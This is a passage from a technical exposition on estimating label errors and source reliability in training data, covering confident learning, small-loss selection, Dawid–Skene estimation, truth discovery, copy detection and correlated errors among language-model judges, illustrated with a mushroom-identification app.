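A reference set is the most direct way to find the rates. Of the mycologist's 200 photographs, about 120 would show poisonous species, and about 12 of those would have wrong captions, an error rate of 10 percent, give or take 5 points.

*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a method that needs no trusted labels. Builders split the captioned photographs into groups and score each group with a classifier trained on the others. The threshold for each label is the average probability that the classifier gives to that label on photographs that carry it. If the threshold for "poisonous" is 0.8, a photograph captioned "edible" that scores 0.85 for "poisonous" counts as a probable error. If 600 photographs of probably poisonous species are captioned "edible" and 5,400 are captioned "poisonous", the estimated error rate for poisonous species is 600 in 6,000, or 10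 percent.

This works only if most of the labels are right, because the classifier learns from the labels it is supposed to check. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested confident learning on scanned documents used to benchmark document classifiers. Seven people reviewed the labels over about two years and found that 11.8 percent of the test pages had a wrong label or one they were unsure about. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2 to 6 percent and found only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the wrong labels. The errors were consistent, so the classifier had learned them as if they were correct. On the image site, confident learning would probably accept the 350 wrong captions of the moonlight mushroom and flag some of the 150 right ones.

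### How often labels are wrong

Even the data used to test models contain many errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets and had people check the labels it flagged. On average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, and the true figure is probably higher because the method misses consistent errors. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked. ReImageNet is a corrected set of labels for the photo collection ImageNet. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), 8.09 percent of 30,908 ReImageNet records had labels that differed from the originals. The paper's method for estimating such a rate checks records one at a time and needed a median of 1,394 checks, which would cost about €7,000 at the mycologist's price.

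Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as truck and deer. Three workers labelled each image, and all three agreed on 60 percent of images. A single worker was wrong about 18 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three was wrong 9 percent of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, single workers were wrong 40 percent of the time. Some of these errors are arguable, as when a worker chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish and the official label was "flatfish".

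The workers confused trucks with automobiles 25 to 30 percent of the time, much more often than they confused most other pairs. When Wei and colleagues split each class into five groups of similar images, the error rates differed between groups far more than chance would allow, so the errors depended on the image as well as its class. To see whether this matters, they trained the same network on the workers' labels and on simulated labels with the same class-to-class error rates, but whose errors did not depend on the individual image.

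| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with workers' errors | Accuracy with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17% | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5 | 56.7 |

With correct labels, the network reached 92.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7 percent on CIFAR-100. Simulated errors in 17 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while the same share of human errors lowered it by 8. On CIFAR-100, both kinds of error lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points.

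### What networks learn first

Neural networks usually fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. Suppose 100 nearly identical photographs show a death cap, and 82 have the caption "poisonous" and 18 "edible". At the start, the classifier gives both labels 50 percent, so each photograph pushes the weights equally hard, and the 82 correct captions outweigh the 18 wrong ones. The pushes balance once the probability of "poisonous" reaches 82 percent, because 82 pushes of 0.18 equal 18 pushes of 0.82. After that, training can reduce the loss further only by memorising details of individual photographs, such as a leaf in the background.

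A photograph with the right caption has a loss of 0.2 at the point of balance, and one with the wrong caption has a loss of 1.7. Builders can therefore stop training early, or keep only the photographs with a small loss. *Co-teaching* (2018) uses this *small-loss selection* with two networks. Each network picks the small-loss examples from a batch and passes them to the other to train on. Because the networks start from different random weights, they make somewhat different mistakes, and each is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

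Other methods treat the suspect images as unlabelled and still learn from them. Wei and colleagues tested one of these, DivideMix, on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent wrong labels from human workers. It reached 92.6 percent accuracy, compared with 95.4 percent with clean labels, though it also uses two networks and extra training techniques. A model can therefore learn despite patterned human errors, at least when the classes are equally common and most labels in each are right.

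Small-loss selection fails for the moonlight mushroom because 70 percent of its captions are "edible", which is wrong. The classifier learns to give "edible" a probability of 70 percent, so the wrong captions have a loss of 0.36 and the correct ones a loss of 1.2. Selection therefore keeps the wrong captions and discards the correct ones.

Small-loss selection can also discard correct labels for something rare. Suppose the site has 20 correctly captioned photographs of a deadly species that looks like a common edible one. Early in training, the classifier gives them a 5 percent probability of "poisonous", for a loss of 3.0. This is higher than the loss on the mislabelled death caps, so selection drops the rare species first. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found the same problem in photographs of skin conditions in which 20 percent of the labels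 were wrong. Early in training, small-loss selection discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare conditions, and accuracy on both fell to zero. It kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the most common condition. Reducible holdout loss has a similar weakness when the held-out data lack the rare species.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) shows that losses are often not comparable between examples with different labels. It proposes averaging each example's loss over all of training and comparing these averages only between examples with the same label. This would help if the captions name species, because the 20 rare photographs would be compared only with each other, but not if the only labels are "edible" and "poisonous".

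Stronger AI models cannot yet reliably separate hard images from mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined benchmarks of images that classifiers get wrong. In one group of images, 32 percent were known to be mislabelled, but AI judges flagged only 17 percent. About three-quarters of the labels they flagged were wrong, but they missed 60 percent of the wrong labels.

### Wrong labels in language-model training

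Random label errors often do little harm to fine-tuning until they are common, even though fine-tuning uses few examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped some of the labels on restaurant and shop reviews that models were learning to sort into positive and negative. The accuracy of Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, was 94.1 percent with correct labels, 91.6 with 20 percent flipped and 85.1 with 40 percent flipped. The much smaller Qwen2 went from 94.4 to 90.7 and then to 57.7. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference. The individual figures are unreliable, since Llama 2 scored higher with 30 percent of the labels flipped than with none.

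Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and patterned errors. They fine-tuned a model that reads a message, such as a support request, and picks one of several named options. A language model had written all 2,818 training examples and their labels. With these labels the fine-tuned model was 86.9 percent accurate. Replacing 10 percent of them with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within chance variation, and replacing 20 percent lowered it by 3.4 points. Replacing 20 percent with the option that the model already tended to confuse with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, to about the same level as training on a fifth of the examples with unaltered labels. Each figure comes from a single run, and the test questions came from the same generator as the training examples.

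Labels written by language models probably contain errors in which a confusable option replaces the right one. Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test questions, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5 percent. In 16 of its 33 disagreements about which option to choose, it picked the option that the trained models tended to confuse with the label. If 3.5 percent of the training labels were wrong, the score would fall by an estimated 0.1 points for random errors and 1.3 for confusable ones, so these labels were good enough to train on in either case.

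*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may consistently misclassify certain topics, or do worse on some styles of language or demographic groups. Asking the same model again may not help, because its repeated answers are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models this correlation and describes methods that use a small random sample of trusted labels to correct statistics computed from the model's labels. These methods need no assumption about how the model errs, because their validity comes from the random sampling.

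The same contrast appears in *reinforcement learning*. A model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, so a wrong score has the same effect as a wrong label. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on programming problems and, with probability p, reversed all the scores for a group of answers. This multiplies the average push on the weights by 1 − 2p, which makes it smaller, but it still points the right way. The model's test score stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0 at error rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent, though the margins of uncertainty were several points wide. The score dropped substantially at 40 percent.

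When Plesner and colleagues replaced the checker with a language model that guessed whether each program would pass, the best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-weight judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-weight judge, compared with 90.0 with the real checker. The two judges differ in both how often they err and the pattern of their errors, so the experiment does not show that the pattern alone lowered the scores. But the pattern could plausibly matter, because a judge tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes. Plesner and colleagues drew the random errors afresh each time a problem came up, so those mistakes could cancel out over training.

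Claims of even greater robustness to wrong labels have not held up. An earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5 percent of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those wrong answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16 percent were right. A model trained without these scored 8 to 10 percent below the one trained on right answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the correct format. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 items from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected human errors in 372 of them (62 percent). Models trained on the uncorrected items were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

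The remedies designed for classifiers do not transfer easily to this kind of training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a transition matrix needs a fixed set of classes, while a mathematics problem has unlimited wrong answers. It adds that the examples with a small loss are not necessarily the useful ones. Zhu and Kang tested a correction based on estimated error rates and several other improved training methods. When half the answers were wrong, none did better than the basic method.

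### What noisy labels alone cannot settle

Some of these difficulties come from the data, not the methods. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that even if the noise depends only on the class, noisy labels determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two, equally common classes.

The image site shows why. Suppose the builders know that 60 percent of the photographs show poisonous species, and see that 66 percent of the captions are "poisonous". Error rates of 10 percent for poisonous species and 30 percent for edible ones would explain this, but so would rates of 0 and 15 percent. If uploaders caption a certain kind of photograph "poisonous" 59 percent of the time, the mushroom has a 48 percent chance of being poisonous under the first pair of rates and a 52 percent chance under the second. The best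 guess therefore changes from edible to poisonous, and no number of further captions can show which pair of rates is right.

In this example, the doubt affects only kinds of photograph that are captioned "poisonous" between 57.5 and 66 percent of the time. The doubt can be much greater with three or more classes, because the proof allows for three classes having exchanged names. Assuming that most labels in each class are right would rule that out.

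When label noise depends on the example, the limit is stricter. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without trusted labels or strong assumptions, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it uses. Training directly on the noisy labels already comes as close to that level as any method can guarantee. Several labels for each example can supply the missing information. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), a problem with C classes needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels per example, or three for two classes and 199 for a hundred. Combining labellers also raises the question of how reliable each one is.

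The mycologist can also check a random sample of 200 photographs. It would include about ten moonlight mushrooms, about seven of them captioned "edible", which is enough to reveal the problem. A species that appears in one photograph out of 2,000 would probably be missing from the sample, so the builders would do better to use some of the checks on photographs captioned as edible species that have a poisonous lookalike. Checking 50 photographs captioned as oyster mushrooms would cost €250.

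## How reliable a source is

If the app's builders knew how often each uploader was right, they could accept captions from the accurate ones without checking every photograph. Builders can estimate a source's reliability by checking a sample of its output, finding out what others think of it, or comparing its statements with those of other sources.

### Checking a sample

If the mycologist checks 20 of a forum member's identifications and finds 16 right, the member is about 80 percent accurate, give or take 18 points. The check costs €100 per member, and most members have posted too little to sample. Builders can instead treat something larger, such as a whole website, as the source, but this works only if pages on the same site are similarly accurate.

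In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation measured how much a page's quality and topic scores depend on its website. Ostendorff scored 3 million documents from about 533,000 websites with ten classifiers, six for quality and four for topic. Differences between websites accounted for 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier, and differences within websites accounted for the rest. The share between websites would be 100 percent if all pages on a site had the same score, and zero if knowing the site did not help to predict a page's score.

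This share determines how many pages a crawler has to sample. If it is one half, differences between sites account for m/(m + 1) of the variation in averages of m pages, which is 50 percent for one page, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. Ostendorff also found that the proportion of high-scoring pages in a sample of three had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the proportion among the site's other pages. The correlation rose to 0.57 with five pages and improved little beyond 15 to 20.

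A crawler can therefore fetch three pages from every site, rank the sites by how those pages score and fetch the remaining pages of the best sites. In simulations with small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every site equally deep. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because a crawler that fetches most pages has few choices left to make. Ostendorff simulated this on pages that Common Crawl had already collected and left out sites with too few of them, so three pages may not be enough elsewhere.

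These scores roughly measure how useful a page is likely to be for training, not whether it is true. An online encyclopedia of folk customs could have hundreds of well-written entries like the one on the garlic test, and the scores of three sampled entries would support crawling all of them. To estimate the site's accuracy, the mycologist would have to check what the sampled pages claim. Three pages might be too few for this, since a site with a uniform style can still be right about some species and wrong about others.

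### Reputation from links

Search engines have long used links as a sign of reputation. PageRank, the best-known method, divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to, so a page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. Harmonic centrality instead scores a site by its distance from other sites. Each site from which a reader can reach it by following links adds 1 divided by the fewest clicks needed. If 10 sites link to it directly and readers can reach it from 20 more in two clicks, it scores 10 + 10, or 20.

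Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality to decide which sites to visit and how deeply to crawl them. When Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch a tenth of the pages, choosing sites by harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random, depending on which classifier scored the pages. A crawler that knew each site's true proportion of high-scoring pages would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. PageRank did about as poorly as harmonic centrality.

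Language explains some of this, because the DCLM classifier wrongly favours non-English sites and centrality also varies with language. Among English sites alone, the classifier's scores rose slightly with centrality, but the correlation was only 0.06. In an earlier experiment that Ostendorff cites, models trained on pages chosen for their number of incoming links reached 69.5 percent of the performance that ideal selection would give, compared with 78.1 percent for models trained on randomly chosen pages.

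Links are more useful for finding spam than for judging how reliable an honest page is. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which the pattern of links around a site identified spam better than the text did. This makes sense because reputable sites seldom link to spam. But a link to an honest page shows only that someone found it worth linking to.

### Reputation from experts and language models

Several organisations rate news outlets for accuracy. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026), a system for scoring web content, converts three sets of ratings to a common scale and takes a weighted average. The researchers gave Media Bias/Fact Check a weight of 0.4, Ad Fontes Media 0.35 and NewsGuard 0.25, based on their view of each one's coverage and rigour. An outlet rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, in that order, would score 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.15, or 0.79.

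Researchers can calculate the weights instead of choosing them by judgement. The *first principal component* of a set of ratings is the weighted sum that preserves the most variation between outlets. Suppose three raters use the same scale, their ratings vary equally, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component then weights them equally and captures (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 87 percent, of the variation. A fourth rater who often disagreed with the others would get a smaller weight, which is sensible if that rater is careless, but not if they were the first to notice that a respected outlet was getting worse.

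An outlet's rating is also an average over everything it publishes. To train their model, Chandra and colleagues gave each article its outlet's score. Most scores were between 0.8 and 1.0, so the researchers damaged some articles to create examples with lower scores. When they replaced words with their opposites, they multiplied the article's score by 0.4. An article from an outlet rated 0.95 would then score 0.38 with its meaning reversed, which is higher than an unaltered article from an outlet rated 0.35.

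Rating agencies do not cover sources such as a mushroom forum, but a language model can be asked to rate any source. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed a model with 7 billion weights screenshots of neutral news articles in which only the newspaper's name changed, and asked whether the source was credible. The model gave odds of about 550 to 1 in favour of the *New York Times* and 100 to 1 against the *National Enquirer*.

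The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, although with so few outlets the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. It gave the *Daily Mail* odds of more than 4 to 1 in favour, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates that paper low, and ranked it above the *Daily Mirror*, which the raters place higher. Larger models came closer to the human ranking. An audit by Yang and Menczer, which Liao and Cao cite, found that models rating news sources by name agreed only moderately with experts. Models were also more willing to rate popular sources, so a small forum would be among the hardest to judge. These results don't show whether models act on such ratings when they answer questions.

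### A source that knows one subject

These forms of reputation usually give a source one score, which can be badly wrong for a particular subject. Suppose a forum member has named 900 mushrooms from Bavaria, 95 percent of them correctly, and 100 from Yunnan, 30 percent of them correctly. The member's overall accuracy is 88.5 percent. An app that relied on this figure would accept the member's names for Yunnan mushrooms, which are usually wrong, and slightly underrate the Bavarian ones.

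Links do not help, because PageRank does not record what the person linking to a page admired. People who link to the member's page for its Bavarian posts raise the score of the whole page, including what it says about Yunnan. An outlet's rating has the same fault if a newspaper with excellent political reporting lets an amateur write its foraging column. Underrating a good source is just as likely. A specialist's website about a single genus may be the best source on it and have hardly any links and no expert rating.

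Sampling works if the builders sample each subject separately. Twenty random posts by this member would include about two from Yunnan, too few to reveal the problem. If the builders checked 20 of the member's Yunnan posts instead, they would find about six right. The more subjects they divide a source into, the more samples they have to check.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several sources answer the same questions, builders can also estimate their accuracy without checking any answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a method for patient records, where observers can make different errors and nobody knows the true answer.

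Suppose three forum members, Anna, Ben and Carl, sort the same photographs into edible and poisonous. Half the photographs show poisonous species. Anna is right 90 percent of the time and Ben and Carl 60 percent, whichever kind of mushroom it is. Their mistakes are independent, so Ben is no more likely to be wrong on a photograph that Carl gets wrong. Two members agree when both are right or both are wrong:

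agreement of Anna and Ben = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Anna and Carl also agree on 58 percent of photographs, and Ben and Carl on 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 percent. These three rates are enough to recover the accuracies. Let a member's *edge* be twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfection an edge of 1. For any two independent members, multiplying out the terms gives:

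2 × agreement − 1 = one member's edge × the other member's edge

The left side is 0.16 for Anna and Ben, 0.16 for Anna and Carl, and 0.04 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying the two values that involve Anna and dividing by the third cancels Ben's and Carl's edges and leaves the square of Anna's, 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 0.9. The same steps give Ben and Carl an edge of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.6 each. The agreement rates would be the same if all three were usually wrong, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the builders have to assume that most members do better than guessing.

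Knowing the accuracies changes how to settle a dispute. When Anna contradicts Ben and Carl, either she is right and both of them are wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, or she is wrong and both of them are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that she is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. A majority vote would always side with Ben and Carl in such a dispute, and over all photographs it would be right 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for Anna alone.

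There is no such shortcut with more sources and more categories, so Dawid and Skene's method works in repeated steps. It can start by treating the majority's answer as correct, which in this example gives Anna an accuracy of 82 percent and Ben and Carl 76 percent each. It then uses these accuracies to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, and uses those probabilities to recalculate the accuracies. The method, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", repeats this until the numbers stop changing. Here the accuracies settle at 90, 60 and 60 percent after many rounds.

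The method also gives each source a separate error rate for each true category. Suppose a cautious member recognises 98 percent of poisonous mushrooms but also calls 40 percent of the edible ones poisonous. This member is about 2.5 times (0.98/0.40) as likely to say "poisonous" about a poisonous species as about an edible one, but 30 times (0.60/0.02) as likely to say "edible" about an edible species as about a poisonous one. The member's "edible" is therefore stronger evidence than their "poisonous", and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

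Weak sources make the estimates fragile, because the estimates here depend on the gap between Ben and Carl's 52 percent agreement and the 50 percent that guessing would give. If the three members had labelled 1,000 photographs in common, chance could easily move that agreement by 1.6 points. At 53.6 percent, Anna's estimated accuracy would fall to 0.8. At 50.4 percent, her estimated edge would be above 1, which is impossible.

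### Truth discovery on the web

Most websites answer few of the same questions, and a question can have many wrong answers. *Truth discovery* methods are adapted to these conditions and estimate the reliability of sites and the truth of their statements together. TruthFinder, by Yin and others, rates a site by the average confidence score of its statements, and a statement by the ratings of the sites that make it.

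According to *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), TruthFinder calculates the probability that a statement is true as the probability that at least one site making it is right. If five sites that are each right 60 percent of the time make the same statement, its probability is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. The opposite statement would also get 99 percent if five equally weak sites made it. TruthFinder reduces this overconfidence by shrinking all its scores by a fixed factor.

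Dong and colleagues instead count the sites on both sides. In their formula, a source with accuracy a multiplies the weight of its answer by n × a/(1 − a), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. An answer nobody gives has a weight of 1, and an answer's probability is its share of the total weight. With two categories, n is 1, so Anna's answer has a weight of 9 and the answer Ben and Carl share has a weight of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Her answer's probability is therefore 0.8, the same as before.

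The number of possible wrong answers matters a great deal. If the members name the species and there are ten wrong names to choose from, Anna's name has a weight of 90 and the name that Ben and Carl share has a weight of 15 × 15, or 225. The probability is now 28 percent for Anna's name and 69 percent for theirs, because two weak sources seldom arrive at the same wrong name by chance. This assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the ten names. If nearly everyone who misidentifies the moonlight mushroom calls it an oyster mushroom, there is effectively one wrong answer, and Anna's name is again more likely to be right.

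Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied truth discovery to the web at Google. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages. Each fact had a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. The programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so a method that ignored misreading would rate good sites as unreliable. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the sites and the programs together.

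In one example, five programs read eight pages to find Obama's nationality. Four pages give it as the USA, two give Kenya, and two do not mention it. The programs report the USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, so counting reports gives a tie. But three of the programs mostly agree with one another, and they supply ten of the USA reports and only six of the Kenya reports. The method therefore estimates that the other two programs often misread pages, and it ignores much of what they report.

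Sparse data was also a problem here, since 74 percent of web addresses supplied fewer than five facts. At its most detailed, the method in *Knowledge-Based Trust* treats each kind of fact on each page as a separate source, so a film site could be reliable about directors and unreliable about birthplaces. It then merges sources with too few facts into larger ones, which loses some of this detail. When the researchers set the starting accuracies from Freebase, an existing database of trusted facts, the most detailed version got better at ranking true facts above false ones. Its score on a standard measure of this rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

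The result was a trust score for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score. Across 2,000 random sites, the two scores were almost unrelated. This is good evidence that links measure popularity rather than accuracy. However, the trust scores rely on facts that programs could extract and compare, and a site's advice on something like telling two mushrooms apart rarely takes that form.

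### When sources copy each other

Copying breaks these methods because members who copy each other agree whether or not they are right. Suppose Ben and Carl share their answers before posting, so that they always agree, but are still right only 60 percent of the time. Anna still agrees with each of them on 58 percent of photographs. The table shows what the formula for three independent members gives in each case.

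| | Ben and Carl independent | Ben and Carl copying |
|---|---|---|
| Anna agrees with Ben | 58% | 58% |
| Anna agrees with Carl | 58% | 58% |
| Ben agrees with Carl | 52% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of Anna | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Estimated accuracy of Ben and Carl | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With copying, the formula rates the two weak members, Ben and Carl, as perfect and Anna, the good one, as barely better than guessing. Using these ratings would mean rejecting Anna's answer on the 42 percent of photographs where she disagrees with them, although she is right on 86 percent of those. More photographs would only make the wrong estimates more precise, and the error can't be detected from the three agreement rates. The mycologist could probably expose it by checking a single photograph where Anna disagrees with the other two, because there is an 86 percent chance that she is right, which would be impossible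 if Ben and Carl were perfect.

In real cases, false news can spread from one source to many others. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two examples, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often give the same right answer but seldom the same wrong one. Dong and colleagues use this to calculate the probability that two sources are dependent, meaning that one copies the other or both draw on a common source:

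probability of dependence = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/α × Tᵗ × Fᶠ × Dᵈ)

α is the probability of dependence before looking at the answers. The small letters count the questions on which the two sources share a true answer (t), share a false answer (f) or differ (d). T, F and D are the factors by which each such question changes the odds against dependence. They depend on the error rate of independent answers, the number of possible wrong answers and the share of a copier's answers that are copied. With values the researchers used for real data (α = 0.2, 20 percent errors, 100 wrong answers, 80 percent copied), T is 0.83, F is 0.0025 and D is 5.

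Suppose two forum members identify the species of the same ten finds and agree on eight. If all eight shared names are right, the probability that one member's answers depend on the other's is 4 percent. It rises to 93 percent if one of the eight is wrong, and to over 99.9 percent if two are wrong.

A shared mistake is much weaker evidence when the mistake is common. If there were only two plausible wrong names, one shared mistake among the eight would make the probability 23 percent instead of 93. Dong and colleagues describe versions of the method that allow for common mistakes. The app's builders therefore have a reason to compare species names rather than judgments of edibility, because any two members who wrongly call a mushroom "edible" have made the same mistake.

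Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating which answers are true and which sources copy, because each estimate depends on the other. Once a pair of sources looks dependent, the second source's vote counts for less. If the probability of dependence is 93 percent and a copier copies 80 percent of its answers, the second vote counts for 1 − 0.8 × 0.93, or about a quarter of a full vote. The vote should not drop to zero, because a copier can also add correct information itself. The method has to look for copying from the start, because otherwise a widely copied source would win the first vote and its errors would be taken as true.

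The researchers tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed the authors of 1,263 books, and checked 100 books against their covers:

| Method | Books with the right authors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 71 |
| Allowing for accuracy of sources | 79 |
| TruthFinder | 83 |
| Allowing for copying | 83 |
| Allowing for accuracy and copying | 87 |
| Also counting similar answers as partial support | 89 |

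Of the 2,916 pairs of shops that listed at least ten of the same books, 508 were probably dependent. The ten shops that others copied most were large but not especially accurate, and the most common answer among them was right for only 58 percent of books. In simulations where four in five sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote. The example of Anna, Ben and Carl shows the same failure, so an app that weights its sources by accuracy needs to look for copying first.

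Checking every pair of sources for copying takes more and more computation as the number of sources grows. In 2015, *Knowledge-Based Trust* listed copy detection across billions of web sources as an unsolved problem, and its scores do not correct for websites that copy data from other sites.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, or have several vote on a label, and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. But models can agree on a wrong answer without copying one another, because they learn from much of the same text. AI-written text that returns to the web may make them more alike.

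Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on questions with more choices, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong.

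The overlap was even larger on a test of Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

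A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation of r, the voters are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

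Kohli estimates that nine independent judges, each as accurate as the models on the panel, would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The real panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the independent judges, because reweighting votes does not make the errors independent.

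These questions were chosen to include many on which people disagree, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli estimated that the difficulty of the questions explained only 7 percent of the gap, or 14 percent when measured more finely. The panel's models date from 2025 or earlier, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors.

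Forecasts show the same pattern, and events settle which ones were right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept a share:

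p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each have an error rate of 20 percent, the chance that both are wrong is 4 percent when their errors are independent and 9.8 percent when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 percent, so greater accuracy helps more here than greater diversity.

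Their measurements on 15 models from five families fit this. In one set of tests, based on verdicts read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Among pairs judged on their written answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

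Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove some shared errors without trusted labels. They ask both models about each claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept "this species is safe to eat" and "this species is not safe to eat", they must share a mistake. In their tests of written answers, this caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted. It cannot catch a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

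The builders need the mycologist for those. If they pay for checks only where sources disagree, nobody will see the mistakes that all the sources make. If several models label the image site's photographs, and their unanimous labels are wrong as often as those in Kohli's test, 100 checks on unanimous labels would find about nine errors for €500. The worst errors would be poisonous species that every model had labelled edible.

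## Learning from other AI systems

Besides voting on a label, a peer can share its data, share the changes that training made to its weights, or write answers for the learner to train on. Text it wrote for someone else may also reach the learner later through the web. The learner can check much less in some of these cases than in others.

| What the peer passes on | What the learner can inspect | What stays hidden |
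|---|---|---|
| Data, such as labelled photographs | Every photograph and label | How the peer chose them |
| Model updates | A list of numbers, and how the updated model does on tests | The photographs behind the numbers |
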